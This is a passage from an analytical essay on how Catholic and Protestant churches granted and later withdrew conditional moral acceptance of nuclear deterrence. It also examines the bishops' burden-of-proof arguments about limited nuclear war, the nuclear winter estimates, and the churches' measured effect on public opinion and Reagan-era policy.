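These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody knows the yearly risk and it has certainly not been steady. The Heidelberg commission thought nuclear war was becoming more and more likely unless states built a lasting world peace. Reuter observed in 2000 that events had not confirmed this forecast.

### The American reviews, 1986 to 1998

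In the spring of 1986 the American Catholic bishops appointed a committee to decide whether they could still accept the possession of nuclear weapons. Joseph Bernardin, who had chaired the drafting of their 1983 letter, also chaired the review. Sojourners magazine argued that the bishops had already waited too long. The American and Soviet arsenals had both grown since 1983, and the magazine argued that even conditional acceptance had helped the public tolerate this growth, because governments justified every new weapon as part of the deterrent.

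The bishops approved the committee's report, *Building Peace*, on 25 June 1988. They judged deterrence mainly by whether it was leading to disarmament, and they continued to accept it conditionally. According to Bullert, a political scientist hostile to the report, many had expected them to reject deterrence completely, but the 1987 missile treaty and Gorbachev's reforms had changed the mood. Pax Christi USA, whose members included more than sixty bishops, complained that the report should have condemned deterrence outright. The treaty was an achievement, but the missiles it abolished carried only a small share of the superpowers' warheads.

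Much of the report concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for defences against missiles. The bishops feared that deploying them would undermine arms control, provoke the Soviet Union to build more missiles, make any crisis during the changeover more dangerous, and use money that the poor needed. They accepted research within the limits of the existing treaty on missile defences, but not a push for deployment. They relied largely on evidence from outside scientific and policy groups, including the American Physical Society. General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, complained that nobody had asked his office for technical information. Bernardin replied that the committee had spent "most of one day" with administration officials.

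The bishops borrowed their criteria for missile defences from Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms negotiators. He had said that a system was worth deploying only if it could survive an attack and if expanding it cost less than adding the missiles needed to overwhelm it. An engineer could at least try to find out whether a proposed system met those conditions, but the bishops had no comparable test for their own permission of deterrence. Bullert noted that they had never announced a morally acceptable rate for dismantling deterrence, so a single treaty could count as sufficient progress in 1988, and nobody could say what would have been too little.

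For the tenth anniversary of their letter, the bishops returned to the subject in *The Harvest of Justice Is Sown in Peace* (1993), which also developed their earlier teaching on nonviolence (Hansen 2013). The Soviet Union had collapsed, and they now wanted governments to treat eliminating nuclear weapons as a practical policy goal, though many people still thought of it as a distant ideal. This standard was stricter than the one in 1983, when a government could meet the third criterion by showing that it was negotiating reductions. But the bishops again set no date by which governments had to adopt the goal, and they did not withdraw the permission.

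In 1998, seventy-five bishops belonging to Pax Christi withdrew their temporary permission for nuclear deterrence. They said they had reluctantly accepted for fifteen years that nuclear weapons might have some legitimacy if the goal was disarmament, but concluded that "this legitimacy is now lacking". The Stimson Center, which quotes the statement, attributes it to the American bishops as a body, but the signers were a minority. They applied the 1983 test of whether deterrence was a step toward disarmament. Their main evidence was that the United States planned to keep relying on nuclear weapons even though the Cold War was over, so deterrence had become the long-term arrangement that the bishops had refused to accept. They also quoted John Paul II's representative at the United Nations as saying that nuclear weapons "cannot be justified".

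That was strong evidence of what Washington intended but weaker evidence that nothing had changed, since the first START treaty had by then limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads. Both arsenals were much larger when the bishops renewed the permission in 1988.

### Rome's withdrawal of its acceptance

Hansen recalls that in 2006 Benedict XVI called governments' reliance on nuclear arms for security "baneful" and "completely fallacious." But the Vatican did not openly challenge the distinction between owning the weapons and using them until December 2014, when it submitted a paper by a commission of experts, *Nuclear Disarmament: Time for Abolition*, to an intergovernmental conference in Vienna.

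The experts concluded that deterrence had not brought disarmament and no longer made sense in a world with several nuclear powers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear powers had promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, while other countries promised not to acquire the weapons. The experts judged that the nuclear powers had not kept their promise. They also argued that deterrence gave other countries a reason to build their own bombs. This claim is harder to support, because North Korea was the only new nuclear power to have emerged since India and Pakistan tested their weapons in 1998. The paper called possession "morally problematic" and, as quoted in *Francis and the Bomb*, a 2024 essay on the change in Catholic teaching, said that it came very close to being evil in itself.

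Pope Francis went further at a Vatican symposium in November 2017, condemning both the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession". His reasons included the danger of an accidental detonation, the money that arsenals take from the poor, and the "false sense of security" they create. At Hiroshima in November 2019, he said that using nuclear weapons in war was immoral, "just as the possessing of nuclear weapons is immoral".

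These reasons differ from John Paul II's earlier test of whether deterrence was leading to disarmament, which a government could answer by negotiating. Francis's objection applies to every arsenal until its owner dismantles it, because a warhead can explode by accident even while its owner is negotiating in good faith. *Francis and the Bomb* calls his condemnation a clear break with his predecessors, though it traces the break to disappointment over the lack of disarmament.

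Others read Francis more narrowly. In a January 2025 article for Commonweal, Alexander Stern reported Cardinal Robert McElroy's view that governments were using deterrence as a "foundational strategy", when the church had accepted it only as an intermediate tool. The Catholic scholar Gerard Powers argued that the church was condemning deterrence as governments now practise it, not deterrence as such. If Powers is right, governments that changed their practice could regain the church's permission. His reading fits the Vatican's complaint about broken promises, but it is hard to find support for it in what Francis said at Hiroshima, where he made no exception for a better sort of deterrent.

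In January 2022 John Wester, the Archbishop of Santa Fe, published the pastoral letter *Living in the Light of Christ's Peace*. His archdiocese includes Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. Stern reports that Wester, like the bishops of 1998, asked whether the interim ethic had produced disarmament. He pointed to a second arms race and the record of nuclear near-misses, and argued that both superpowers had always mixed deterrence with preparations to fight a nuclear war. The 1983 letter had ruled out such preparations. Wester also described the harm from uranium mining, test fallout and radioactive waste. Deterrence does this harm even when it succeeds, and none of the three criteria of 1983 took it into account.

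*Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, is mostly about artificial intelligence, but in paragraph 194 he rejected the "widespread yet erroneous belief that nuclear deterrence is an indispensable prerequisite for security". In paragraph 205 he denied that peace is utopian, and elsewhere he described diplomacy as work that takes perseverance and patience. He disputed the assumption behind the permission, that governments had nothing better to rely on in the meantime, rather than asking whether deterrence had made enough progress. His evidence was historical, including the rebuilding of Europe after 1945 and the growth of international institutions. Critics could reply that western Europe was rebuilt under American nuclear protection.

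Cusimano Love (2026), who advises the Vatican's mission to the United Nations, finds "no daylight" between Leo and Francis in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*. She calls the American bishops' 1983 acceptance of nuclear deterrence "lower-level Catholic teaching, now outdated". Rank alone does not settle the matter. An encyclical outranks a letter from one country's bishops, but the bishops had taken their acceptance from a pope's message to the United Nations, and Francis condemned possession in speeches. Paragraph 194 of Leo's encyclical is also milder than what Francis said. A government could agree with Leo that deterrence is not indispensable and still want to keep it until something better is in place, whereas Francis had called possession itself immoral.

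### Duties in the meantime

If possessing nuclear weapons is immoral, Catholics who look after them need to know whether they may keep their jobs. Joseph Fahey, an American Catholic scholar, argued in 2020 that Catholics could no longer plan, fund or help to operate nuclear forces, and that those who did so should find other work. *Francis and the Bomb* argues instead that possession is wrong but, unlike use, not wrong in itself, because a government can own the weapons and never fire them. It concludes that, until the pope or the bishops rule otherwise, a Catholic may stay at a nuclear post but must refuse an order to launch.

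Gollwitzer proposed nearly the same thing in 1959, and McMahan's objection to bluffing applies to it, since a deterrent still works if a few crew members intend to refuse, but not if the whole crew does. John O'Connor, who later sat on both of Bernardin's committees, warned as a military chaplain in 1976 that if the church condemned deterrence, no commander could trust a Catholic with nuclear weapons.

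McElroy said that the church's position was "not a judgment on individual action" and applied to states and institutions. That may comfort a junior officer, but a state can keep its weapons ready only if individuals act. Francis also gave governments little guidance. He did not say whether a state that accepted his condemnation had to dismantle its weapons at once or could reduce them in step with its rivals, or how it might protect itself while disarming. Drew Christiansen, a Jesuit scholar, thought Francis had deliberately left people room to use their consciences. This sympathetic explanation may well be true, but it leaves a minister who wants to obey the pope to choose among several incompatible policies.

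### The German church changes its mind twice

In October 1981, as NATO was preparing to deploy new missiles in West Germany, the West German church renewed the permission it had given twenty-two years earlier. In a memorandum quoted by Wiechmann (2017), it declared that taking part in nuclear deterrence continued to be ("weiterhin") a "still" possible choice for Christians. The Protestant churches in East Germany instead renounced the "spirit, logic and practice of deterrence" in 1983.

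Reuter argued in 2000 that the permission had expired with the Cold War. The best reason for it had been the need to preserve Western political life against a powerful opponent, but NATO was now far stronger than any rival, and no member's survival was under threat. NATO had also taken on tasks well beyond defending its own territory, so extending the "still" of 1959 would mean granting a new permission for a different purpose.

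In 2007 the council of the Protestant Church in Germany (EKD) came to a similar conclusion. Humanistische Union's *Die Rückkehr des Sowohl-als-auch in der Atomfrage* quotes the council, which wrote that the threat of nuclear weapons could no longer count as legitimate self-defence and doubted that deterrence still worked. The council relied partly on a 1996 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, though the judges left open the case of a state fighting for its survival.

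*Zur Aktualität der Komplementarität in der Friedensethik* reports that the council and its advisers accepted the moral judgment but disagreed about what policy should follow. As Werkner complains, the memorandum set out both the view that deterrence "remains a valid principle" and the view that it does not, without reconciling them. The church had withdrawn its permission without telling Germany to do anything differently, such as sending home the American bombs stored in the country. When a later church text did not mention deterrence, the Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, took this to mean that the "still" of 1959 was in force again. Nobody had specified how the permission was supposed to end, so readers could only guess whether it applied.

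After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EKD council decided that September to rethink its teaching on peace. It published *Welt in Unordnung* (2025) after three years of consultation and argument. The council wrote that owning nuclear weapons and threatening to use them contradict the spirit of a just peace, and that ethics requires outlawing them. But it wrote that possession may be politically necessary, because a state that gave the weapons up could be in serious danger while others kept theirs. The council held that leaders incur guilt whichever they choose, and it saw no way out at present. In the foreword, Bishop Kirsten Fehrs, who chaired the council, called the situation a transitional solution that Christians must aim to overcome.

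*Friedensethik unter neuen Vorzeichen* describes this as giving up the categorical no to possession. Reuter's reasoning from 2000 gives the change some support. If the permission lapsed because nobody threatened NATO's survival, it could apply again once somebody did. But the council went further than this reasoning supports, because a threat from Russia does not establish that nuclear weapons are the only protection against it. To its credit, the council called for NATO to develop initiatives for organising security permanently without nuclear weapons, though it set no date for NATO to report back.

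Campaigners were not persuaded. The doctors' organisation IPPNW (2026) quoted the memorandum's statement that nuclear weapons are "in no way" legitimate next to its statement that possession may be necessary for security. *ICAN Statement zur EKD Friedensdenkschrift 2025* (ICAN Deutschland, 2025) objected that deterrence works only if each side believes the other is willing to fire, so anyone who calls possession necessary implicitly justifies use. This conclusion is too hasty, since Kavka and the French bishops had both defended making a threat while condemning carrying it out. But the objection does show that the council's discussion of guilt leaves unclear whether the soldiers who share in that guilt may obey an order to launch.

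Anselm (2026), who helped lead the drafting, replied that critics had read the memorandum as a political programme when it was meant to sharpen readers' own judgment. That is a fair account of such a memorandum's purpose, but a government seeking the church's approval will find the sentence about political necessity more useful than the invitation to reflect.

### No date, no measure and no judge

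None of these bodies had said in advance when its permission would end, how it would measure progress, or who would decide. Cardinal Krol's warning to the Senate came closest, but it applied only if the hope of disarmament disappeared, and that hope can last a long time.

Without an agreed measure of progress, people could draw opposite conclusions from the same events. The limit on long-range warheads fell by roughly three-quarters between the first START treaty and New START, signed in 2010, though the two treaties counted warheads differently. Someone who judged progress by warheads could have renewed the permission in 2010, while someone who asked whether governments intended to give up deterrence would have refused. To win support for New START in the Senate, the Obama administration had agreed to modernise the American arsenal, and Hansen found that in 2013 the United States was spending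 more than $30 billion a year on weapons that had become a permanent part of its strategy. Cusimano Love wrote that by the summer of 2026 none of the nuclear-armed states was negotiating about disarmament. On that evidence, it would be hard to say that governments were meeting John Paul II's condition, even on a generous reading.

The verdict also depended on who was judging. In 1988 the bishops were reviewing their own decision under the same chairman, and people who have granted a permission have some reason to conclude that it is working. The later judges were a minority of the same bishops, a Vatican commission, two popes and one archbishop. Most of them were more severe, but they also decided at the time of judging what evidence to count. A defence minister could therefore dismiss an unfavourable verdict as the result of a change of personnel in the church.

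Defenders of the permission can answer that it did some good while it lasted. Stern thinks that the bishops and the nuclear freeze movement probably restrained the Reagan administration and encouraged it to negotiate, though he grants that historians dispute how much. Werkner credits the years of deterrence with treaties that slowed the arms race and limited the spread of the weapons. Officials may also listen more readily to a church that accepts part of their policy. Bernard Prusak, a Catholic philosopher, argued that simply condemning every form of deterrence would alienate policymakers, but Sojourners believed that conditional acceptance gave them moral cover. We cannot tell from the treaties which view is right, because nobody knows what governments would have done if the churches had condemned deterrence from the start.

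A fixed date would also have been risky. If the bishops had announced in 1983 that their permission would end in 1990, Moscow could have stalled, hoping that Catholic support for the American deterrent would collapse then. The deadline might also have fallen in the middle of a crisis. Neither risk applies to a measure of progress or an independent judge. The bishops could have said, for example, that every three years people who had not drafted the letter would judge whether the number of warheads had fallen and whether either side had deployed a new first-strike weapon.

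Raymond Juzaitis, a nuclear engineer who held senior posts at the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, thinks that Francis gave up on the permission too early. Writing in Commonweal in April 2025, he argued that deterrence together with negotiated arms control was still the safest course, especially as China becomes a third nuclear superpower. He pointed out that abolition would require inspectors to count warheads, components and eventually nuclear material in many countries, with a level of trust that states have never shown. This is a real difficulty that church statements have seldom discussed in detail. But Juzaitis also wrote that people may not develop the outlook needed for a world without nuclear weapons until the end of history, and that war will last as long as sin does. A permission that lasts that long is no longer an interim ethic. Reuter had found the same permission,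 lasting until the Last Judgement, in the looser reading of the Heidelberg Theses.

Stern draws a different lesson from the failure. He accepts that what the church meant as a temporary measure has become "a permanent ideology". But he does not expect any nuclear power to disarm alone and all at once, so he thinks the church needs a new interim ethic. He wants it to describe a route from the present arsenals to a minimum deterrent, and then to no nuclear weapons.

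## Who must prove that the danger can be controlled

The churches' disagreement over how long deterrence could last was partly about a danger nobody could measure, because no two countries had ever fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons. The American Catholic bishops had to judge how such a war would go, and the experts disagreed. In 1983 the bishops required proof from people who believed that governments could keep a nuclear war limited. They told people who wanted them to condemn deterrence that the question was too technical and too hypothetical.

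### Six questions about a limited war

In a limited nuclear war, each side would fire a small number of weapons, probably at military targets, and then stop. By paragraph 157 of their letter, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops had already ruled out destroying cities and starting a nuclear war, which left a limited reply to a nuclear attack. They called the expert debate about this inconclusive and said they were not trying to settle it. In paragraph 158 they asked:

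1. Would leaders have enough information to know what was happening?
2. Could they make extraordinarily precise decisions under stress, with very little time and only fragmentary information?
3. Could commanders keep to selected targets amid the destruction and confusion?
4. Accidents had happened in peacetime, so what assurance was there against computer errors during a nuclear exchange?
5. Would a war that strategists called limited still cause millions of casualties?
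6. How limited would the long-term effects be, including radiation, famine and economic breakdown?

The question about computers had a recent basis in an incident in June 1980, when a faulty chip made American warning computers report Soviet missiles that did not exist, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers soon recognised the mistake, but they did so in peacetime, without the disruption of an attack. The questions about casualties and long-term effects would matter even if leaders kept perfect control, because a war that stopped exactly where they intended could still do far too much harm.

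The bishops said they would remain highly sceptical until someone answered these questions satisfactorily, and that "the burden of proof" lay on anyone who thought meaningful limits were possible. They based this on the just war rule that a government needs a reasonable hope of success before it fights. Once a nuclear exchange has begun, that hope depends on keeping it limited, so a government that wants to take the risk must show that it can limit the exchange. In paragraph 161 they wrote that going from conventional to nuclear war meant entering a world with "no experience of control, much testimony against its possibility". They concluded that nothing morally justified exposing humanity to this risk.

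The lack of experience in controlling a nuclear exchange proves little by itself, since nobody had experience of losing control of one either, so the argument depends heavily on the testimony. In 1982 four former senior officials, including McNamara and the diplomat George Kennan, had written that nobody had ever given a persuasive reason to expect even the smallest use of nuclear weapons to stay limited, and the bishops quoted them. General A. S. Collins, a former deputy commander of the US Army in Europe, said from his combat experience that commanders would have too little time and information to control escalation. Harold Brown wrote in 1978, while he was defence secretary, that he thought the odds were high that both sides would lose control. His statement counts against Zagano's suspicion that the committee believed only former officials.

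These people knew a great deal about war and government, but they were still guessing. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who had criticised the bishops in *Commentary*, described a nuclear attack small enough to leave the victim "an obvious continuing stake in survival". This case supports the opposite guess, because leaders whose country was mostly intact would have a strong reason to stop. They would also need a plan that let them stop, and a government convinced that limits are impossible may never make one. The bishops did ask for stronger command and control to prevent accidental and unauthorised launches, and the same improvements might help leaders end a war.

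The bishops refused to justify moving from conventional to nuclear war, but that conclusion does not cover a government that replies to a nuclear attack. This may be why they never forbade a limited reply outright. They wrote only that the first imperative was to prevent any use of nuclear weapons, and that they hoped leaders would resist the idea that a nuclear war could be limited or won.

### An easier test for deterrence

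The bishops cited uncertainty both as a reason not to condemn deterrence and as a reason to forbid anyone to start a nuclear war. In paragraph 192 they declined to condemn deterrence because doing so required "highly technical judgments about hypothetical events". In paragraph 193 they restated their deep scepticism about any use of nuclear weapons, and in paragraph 194 they rejected the assurance that "our" side had plans for limited or discriminate use. They noted that many people thought a single short-range weapon could cause panic, with unpredictable results. They then gave "political, psychological, and technological uncertainty" as their reason for adding moral prohibitions to the political barrier against nuclear weapons.

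The bishops used two standards of proof. They required proof from anyone who thought a nuclear war could stay limited, but not from those who thought deterrence prevented war. The difference was clearest in the second draft, which Keyes quoted in Crisis Magazine. In it the bishops called the claim that deterrence prevents the use of nuclear weapons "not subject to conclusive proof or disproof", and said they were sceptical of it but could not simply dismiss it. *Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence*, a later study, describes their position as "reluctant deference" to the prevailing belief that national security depended on deterrence and that there was no workable alternative. If they had demanded proof from the defenders of deterrence too, no government could have supplied it. The bishops themselves wrote that the world could not risk "one serious mistake" with these weapons.

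The best defence of the two standards is that they applied to different choices. Starting a nuclear exchange is a new act, and a government can avoid its dangers by not starting one. In 1983 neither superpower could avoid danger by giving up deterrence, because its rival would still have had thousands of warheads. Keyes argued that American weakness would increasingly tempt an adversary, and called such weakness "an occasion for sin". If the bishops had forbidden every course that nobody could prove safe, they would have had to forbid both keeping the deterrent and dismantling it. They therefore had to compare the two dangers on the available evidence.

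This defence is sound within its limits, and it is better than the bishops' own in paragraph 192. Their defence would count equally against their ban on first use, because refusing to use nuclear weapons first could also be dangerous if NATO were losing a conventional war.

The defence also does not cover everything a government does to maintain deterrence. Deploying a new missile is a new act, and a government can usually decline to do it without disarming. The bishops could have required proof that each new weapon would make war less likely, and they came close to this when they asked whether a new weapon would help disarmament. They could also have required governments to justify not making the next small reduction in their arsenals. Their argument against sudden disarmament is no reason to exempt governments from either demand.

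### Who was competent to judge

When the American bishops met their European colleagues at the Vatican in January 1983, Bernardin said that the two groups agreed on the church's principles. Any differences came from applying those principles "to concrete reality", he said, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Bishops end Vatican talks on A-arms pastoral letter*. Critics thought bishops had no special ability to write the part of the letter that applied the principles.

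Benestad, writing in Crisis Magazine, accepted the bishops' involvement in politics. But he wanted them to say clearly when a position was not official teaching, to learn the reasoning behind every serious alternative, and to show in their text or notes that they knew the relevant arguments. He quoted the chairman of the West German bishops' conference, who said there was room for different opinions on how best to secure peace, and that the church could not present one of them as the only Christian option.

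Crisis Magazine's *Preparing for the Synod on the Laity* argued for a stricter division of labour, in which bishops, as church leaders, would leave specific judgments on disputed military matters to believers as citizens. It acknowledged that the bishops had said their statements varied in authority, but said this was not enough to clear up the confusion.

The bishops had tried hard to prevent that confusion. In an endnote they allowed that Catholics could disagree even about no first use. They also quoted the Second Vatican Council's warning that nobody may claim the church's authority for a personal view on such questions. But "no moral justification" is a strong phrase for a conclusion that a Catholic may reject. An officer who read paragraph 161 without the notes could easily have thought it was binding.

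In *Bishops in the Dark*, published in Crisis Magazine, the conservative writer Dinesh D'Souza made the harshest attack on the bishops' competence. About two years after the vote, he telephoned or visited several bishops, chosen at random, he said, and questioned them about defence and economics. Edward O'Donnell of St. Louis was puzzled by "hard target kill capability", a term for a missile's power to destroy a protected silo. Nevin Hayes of Chicago admitted, "I'm not that well informed." D'Souza concluded that the bishops simply trusted their policy staff. He named only six bishops, and he chose questions that would embarrass them. A bishop can ask whether a commander under attack would know what was happening without knowing the size of the defence budget. Still, O'Donnell's puzzlement is hard to excuse, because the bishops had opposed certain missiles partly for having that capability.

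Davidson, the army chaplain, gave a fairer assessment. Like the bishops, he was sceptical that a nuclear war could be limited, and he praised them for labelling their technical recommendations as prudential. But he doubted that churches had the expertise to say where armies should place their weapons. He also thought churches had not adequately addressed the balance of forces or agreements that nobody could verify, so their criticism often amounted to "Ain't it awful?" He wanted them either to consider these matters or to offer less comprehensive advice.

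Defenders of the letter could point out, as the editors at America did, that the conventional wisdom among strategic planners had done little to curb the arms race. Some strategists took the bishops seriously enough to argue with them at length, including Colin Gray (1983), who was largely critical of the second draft.

Strategists also have no special authority over who should bear the burden of proof. An engineer can estimate how often a warning system will fail, but cannot determine from that how much evidence a government should have before it risks other people's lives. Bishops are at least as well placed as generals to answer that question. But judging whether the evidence meets the standard takes technical knowledge. *After Tension, Detente* reports that British Catholic bishops took a paper of concise questions to the foreign secretary, Francis Pym, in December 1982. They did not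 need to be strategists to ask good questions, but they faced the same difficulty in judging the answers.

When the American bishops discussed civil defence, they did not know whether shelters and evacuation plans would protect anyone, so they sensibly asked for an independent commission of scientists, engineers and weapons experts to find out. They did not propose a similar commission for the six questions about limited war, although it could have examined at least the communications and the computers.

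### The Methodists and nuclear winter

The United Methodist bishops consulted experts including scientists, members of Congress and Reagan administration officials for *In Defense of Creation*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bishops Prepare Anti-Nuke Letter*. They issued the document in 1986 "under the darkening shadows of a threatening nuclear winter", a phrase quoted in Political Theology's *On the 25th Anniversary of the United Methodist Bishops*.

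The prediction was less than three years old. Five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, had published it in *Science* in December 1983. They calculated that smoke and dust from a war of several thousand megatons could reduce daylight to a few percent of normal and lower temperatures over land to between −15 and −25 °C. An attacker might starve its own people even if the victim never fired back, and people in neutral countries would starve too. But the scientists' model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not properly represent winds or the warmth of the oceans.

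In the summer of 1986, months after the Methodists adopted their letter, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that three-dimensional models showed much milder cooling. They thought the most apocalyptic outcomes were extremely unlikely, though they still expected serious harm to farming far from the fighting. The danger looked worse again in 2007, when Alan Robock and two colleagues used a modern climate model and found that 150 million tonnes of smoke would cool the world by an average of 7 to 8 °C for several years. In 2018, however, a team at Los Alamos calculated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would send far less soot into the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed. Scientists still disagree about how much of a bombed city would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

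How much the 1986 revision weakened the Methodists' case depends on who had the burden of proof. If a government had to show that a nuclear war would not cause a global famine, the milder estimate did not help it much, because a serious risk to harvests remained. But if the churches had to show that the famine would happen, their evidence had become considerably weaker within a few months. The Methodists also argued from discrimination and proportionality, and those arguments did not depend on nuclear winter. Still, they took a risk by giving such a new result so much prominence. They had called the winter "threatening", which left room for doubt, but a preacher said in a sermon at Duke University that the bishops "foretell a nuclear apocalypse" (*The Things That Make for Peace*, Religion Online).

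### Comparing risks or waiting for proof

A government facing a danger like this can estimate the probabilities and choose the course with the least expected harm. Or it can refuse to take a potentially dangerous step until someone has shown that it is safe, which regulators often call the precautionary principle.

Comparing expected harms works badly when the worst outcome is enormous and its probability is a guess. Suppose a government is losing a conventional war and expects a million more deaths if the fighting continues. An adviser says that one nuclear weapon would end the war but might start an exchange that kills 500 million people. Leaving aside the deaths from that first weapon, firing it lowers the expected number of deaths if the chance of escalation is below 0.2 percent. But no one has the experience to tell a 0.1 percent chance from a 0.4 percent chance, and a government desperate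 to avoid defeat has a strong motive to believe the lower figure.

Waiting for proof is the better rule here, because the government can refuse to fire and the harm of firing could never be undone. But the rule is a bad one when waiting is itself deadly. In reflections on the energy crisis published by the USCCB, a Catholic committee pointed out that developing an energy source may kill some people, while not developing it may kill others if supply falls short. If planners demand proof of safety only for the new source, they ignore the people who die without it. The committee added that planners should especially avoid exposing people to a danger they had no chance to accept or reject. People in neutral countries would have had no such chance in a nuclear war.

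The rule can also require evidence that nobody can get without taking the step it forbids. The same problem arises when people ask AI developers to prove a system safe. Only a nuclear war could show conclusively that leaders can keep one limited. The rule should still hold for nuclear war, but this problem would be a serious objection if the forbidden step were likely to save many lives. A small, reversible trial can sometimes provide the evidence. Kennedy could have resumed nuclear testing if Khrushchev had not responded to his 1963 announcement, but a president who fires one nuclear weapon to see whether the war stays limited cannot undo it.

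## What effect the churches had on opinion and policy

Churches could ask governments to prove they had a danger under control, but no government had to answer. The churches had to work through other people, mainly the laity, who could vote, and the officials who made nuclear policy. In April 1983 Joseph Bernardin told several thousand Catholic educators that he hoped the American bishops' letter would not end up "gathering dust on the shelf" (Education Week, 1983).

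A church deserves credit for a change only if the change would have come later, or not at all, without the church. This is hard to establish for the early 1980s, because millions of people who had never read a pastoral letter wanted much the same things as the bishops.

### Catholic opinion before and after the letter

The best evidence on opinion comes from the General Social Survey, in which the National Opinion Research Center asks a fresh sample of Americans each round what they think of spending on "the military, armaments and defense". The center conducted its 1983 interviews shortly before the bishops voted in May, and its next round the following spring. Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, compared the two rounds and reported in 1985 that Catholic opposition to weapons spending had risen by 20 percent.

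The political scientist Kenneth Wald examined the same surveys more carefully in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (1992) and concluded that the letter had produced a "sharp but short-lived" reaction against military spending among Catholics. He had some good reasons to credit the letter. Catholics with strong ties to their church reacted most, as one would expect if the message had come from the church, whereas most earlier studies had found devout Catholics to be more nationalistic than other Catholics. Catholic opinion on domestic spending hardly changed, so Catholics had not simply become more liberal overall. Protestants were a useful comparison group because they had lived through the same events, including the November 1983 broadcast of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war. In 1984 Catholics and Protestants differed significantly on the original question.

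The evidence also has weaknesses. In 1984 the survey's designers tried three versions of the question, and Greeley used only the people who heard the old one. About 1,500 people took part, roughly a quarter of them Catholic, so only around 125 Catholics heard the old version. A percentage based on so few people can easily be wrong by nine points in either direction. Wald enlarged the group by adding people who had heard a version about "national defense", because their answers followed the same pattern overall. But Henry Kenski and William Lockwood found a significant gap between Catholics and Protestants only on the old wording, and they suspected that the wording had created it. Wald thought the old question was more precise, but he admitted that it asked about military spending in general, while the bishops had written mainly about nuclear weapons.

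The 1983 interviews were also an imperfect baseline, because the bishops' second draft had been in the news since the previous autumn. Some Catholics may have changed their minds before the first interview, and the comparison would then understate the effect. On balance, the letter probably changed churchgoing Catholics' opinions for a year or so. By 1985, Catholics were only five points more likely than Protestants to tell Gallup that the country spent too much on defence, about the same gap as before the letter.

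The University of Notre Dame's study of Catholic parishes found in 1983 that 92 percent of Catholics supported a bilateral freeze on nuclear weapons. Jim Castelli, who wrote a book about the letter, said in U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988) that Gallup had put Catholic support at between 70 and 84 percent from 1982 to 1984, and he credited the letter with the difference. But Notre Dame surveyed registered parishioners, while Gallup counted anyone who claimed to be Catholic, and the two may well have worded the question differently. Notre Dame also had no earlier comparable survey.

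Castelli himself said that American Catholics had been doves since mid-1966 and that bishops very often agree with the majority of their people. The freeze was also popular with other Americans. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the historian Henry Maar cites a March 1982 Newsweek poll in which 60 percent favoured it and a Gallup poll in which evangelicals favoured it by more than three to one. Although the Notre Dame figure is good evidence that parishioners agreed with their bishops, it is very weak evidence that the bishops had persuaded them.

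The laity may even have influenced the bishops. The Jesuit sociologist John Coleman suggested to *Time* that the bishops had addressed the arms race partly to regain credibility with lay Catholics, most of whom ignored the church's ban on birth control. *Religion and Foreign Policy Attitudes* (1994), a study of opinion about the Gulf War, found that Catholics remained relatively dovish after the Cold War, which we would also expect if the letter had made no lasting difference.

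### What the White House tried to do

Reagan's staff expected the letter to do them real damage. Reagan had beaten Carter among Catholics by only 47 percent to 46 in 1980, and the Republicans lost seven percent of the Catholic vote in the 1982 midterm elections. Maar found several White House memos about the problem. In April 1982 Thomas Melady, a Catholic academic in the Education Department, urged the administration to "seize the peace initiative in Catholic circles". Another aide, Red Cavaney, thought clergy would lend the freeze campaign moral weight and advised colleagues not to deride its supporters. An anonymous memo that December proposed using Reagan's opposition to abortion to divide the bishops. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* reports that the White House also set up an interdepartmental group to counter the freeze campaign.

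Officials also argued with the bishops in private. The Reagan Library's folder of White House papers, *American Bishops on Nuclear Policy, 1982-1983 (3)*, includes a record of a meeting on 13 May 1982 between the drafting committee and Eugene Rostow, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in which nobody seems to have changed their mind. Rostow told the bishops that the greatest danger was nuclear blackmail, not the use of the weapons. Bernardin asked why the administration still opposed the SALT II treaty, and Rostow said that it would have left American land-based missiles vulnerable. Another committee member, Bishop George Fulcher, asked how seriously Moscow would negotiate if the United States first needed years to catch up. Rostow replied that the United States wanted equality and was therefore justified in asking the Soviets to give up more.

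A month later an official at the same agency wrote a three-page rebuttal of a pastoral letter by James Hickey, the Archbishop of Washington. The official complained that Hickey wanted legitimate defence but offered no alternative to nuclear deterrence, and that Hickey had not referred his parishioners to any government publication. Matthew Murphy, who had written up Rostow's meeting, was still working on the subject in 1987. According to Bullert, he published a book accusing Catholic educators of turning the bishops' letter into a plea for outright pacifism.

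In public, officials stayed polite. Maar says they repeatedly claimed to disagree with nothing in the letter, a tactic that made it harder to use the letter against them. Reagan defended deterrence to a Catholic audience in Hartford in August 1982 and got only "mild applause" for that part of his speech. Vernon Walters, an ambassador at large and a devout Catholic, visited the Vatican unannounced. Two conservative columnists reported that he had gone to persuade the pope to restrain the American bishops. The purpose of the visit is disputed, and it would be rash to credit Walters with the changes the Vatican later suggested.

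The administration did get some of what it wanted. Bernardin said the committee had made the third draft more "flexible" to take account of the views of Reagan officials and conservative clergy. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *US welcomes a change in bishops' A-arms letter*, the State Department welcomed the draft and said it reflected a far better understanding of American strategy. The bishops withdrew one of these concessions before voting but kept others in the final letter. The government's influence on the bishops is therefore the easiest influence to document in this episode.

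The White House had probably overestimated the danger. Reagan carried 49 states eighteen months after the bishops' vote, as Wilson Quarterly's *Long March* points out, and he won a majority of Catholics. Many of them presumably voted on the economy. Reagan was also offering renewed arms talks by then, so Catholics who agreed with the bishops' letter could vote for him without feeling that they had ignored it.

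### Targeting, the freeze and the MX

The American bishops wanted a good many changes in nuclear policy, and some events in the following years resembled what they had asked for.

| Issue | What the bishops wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
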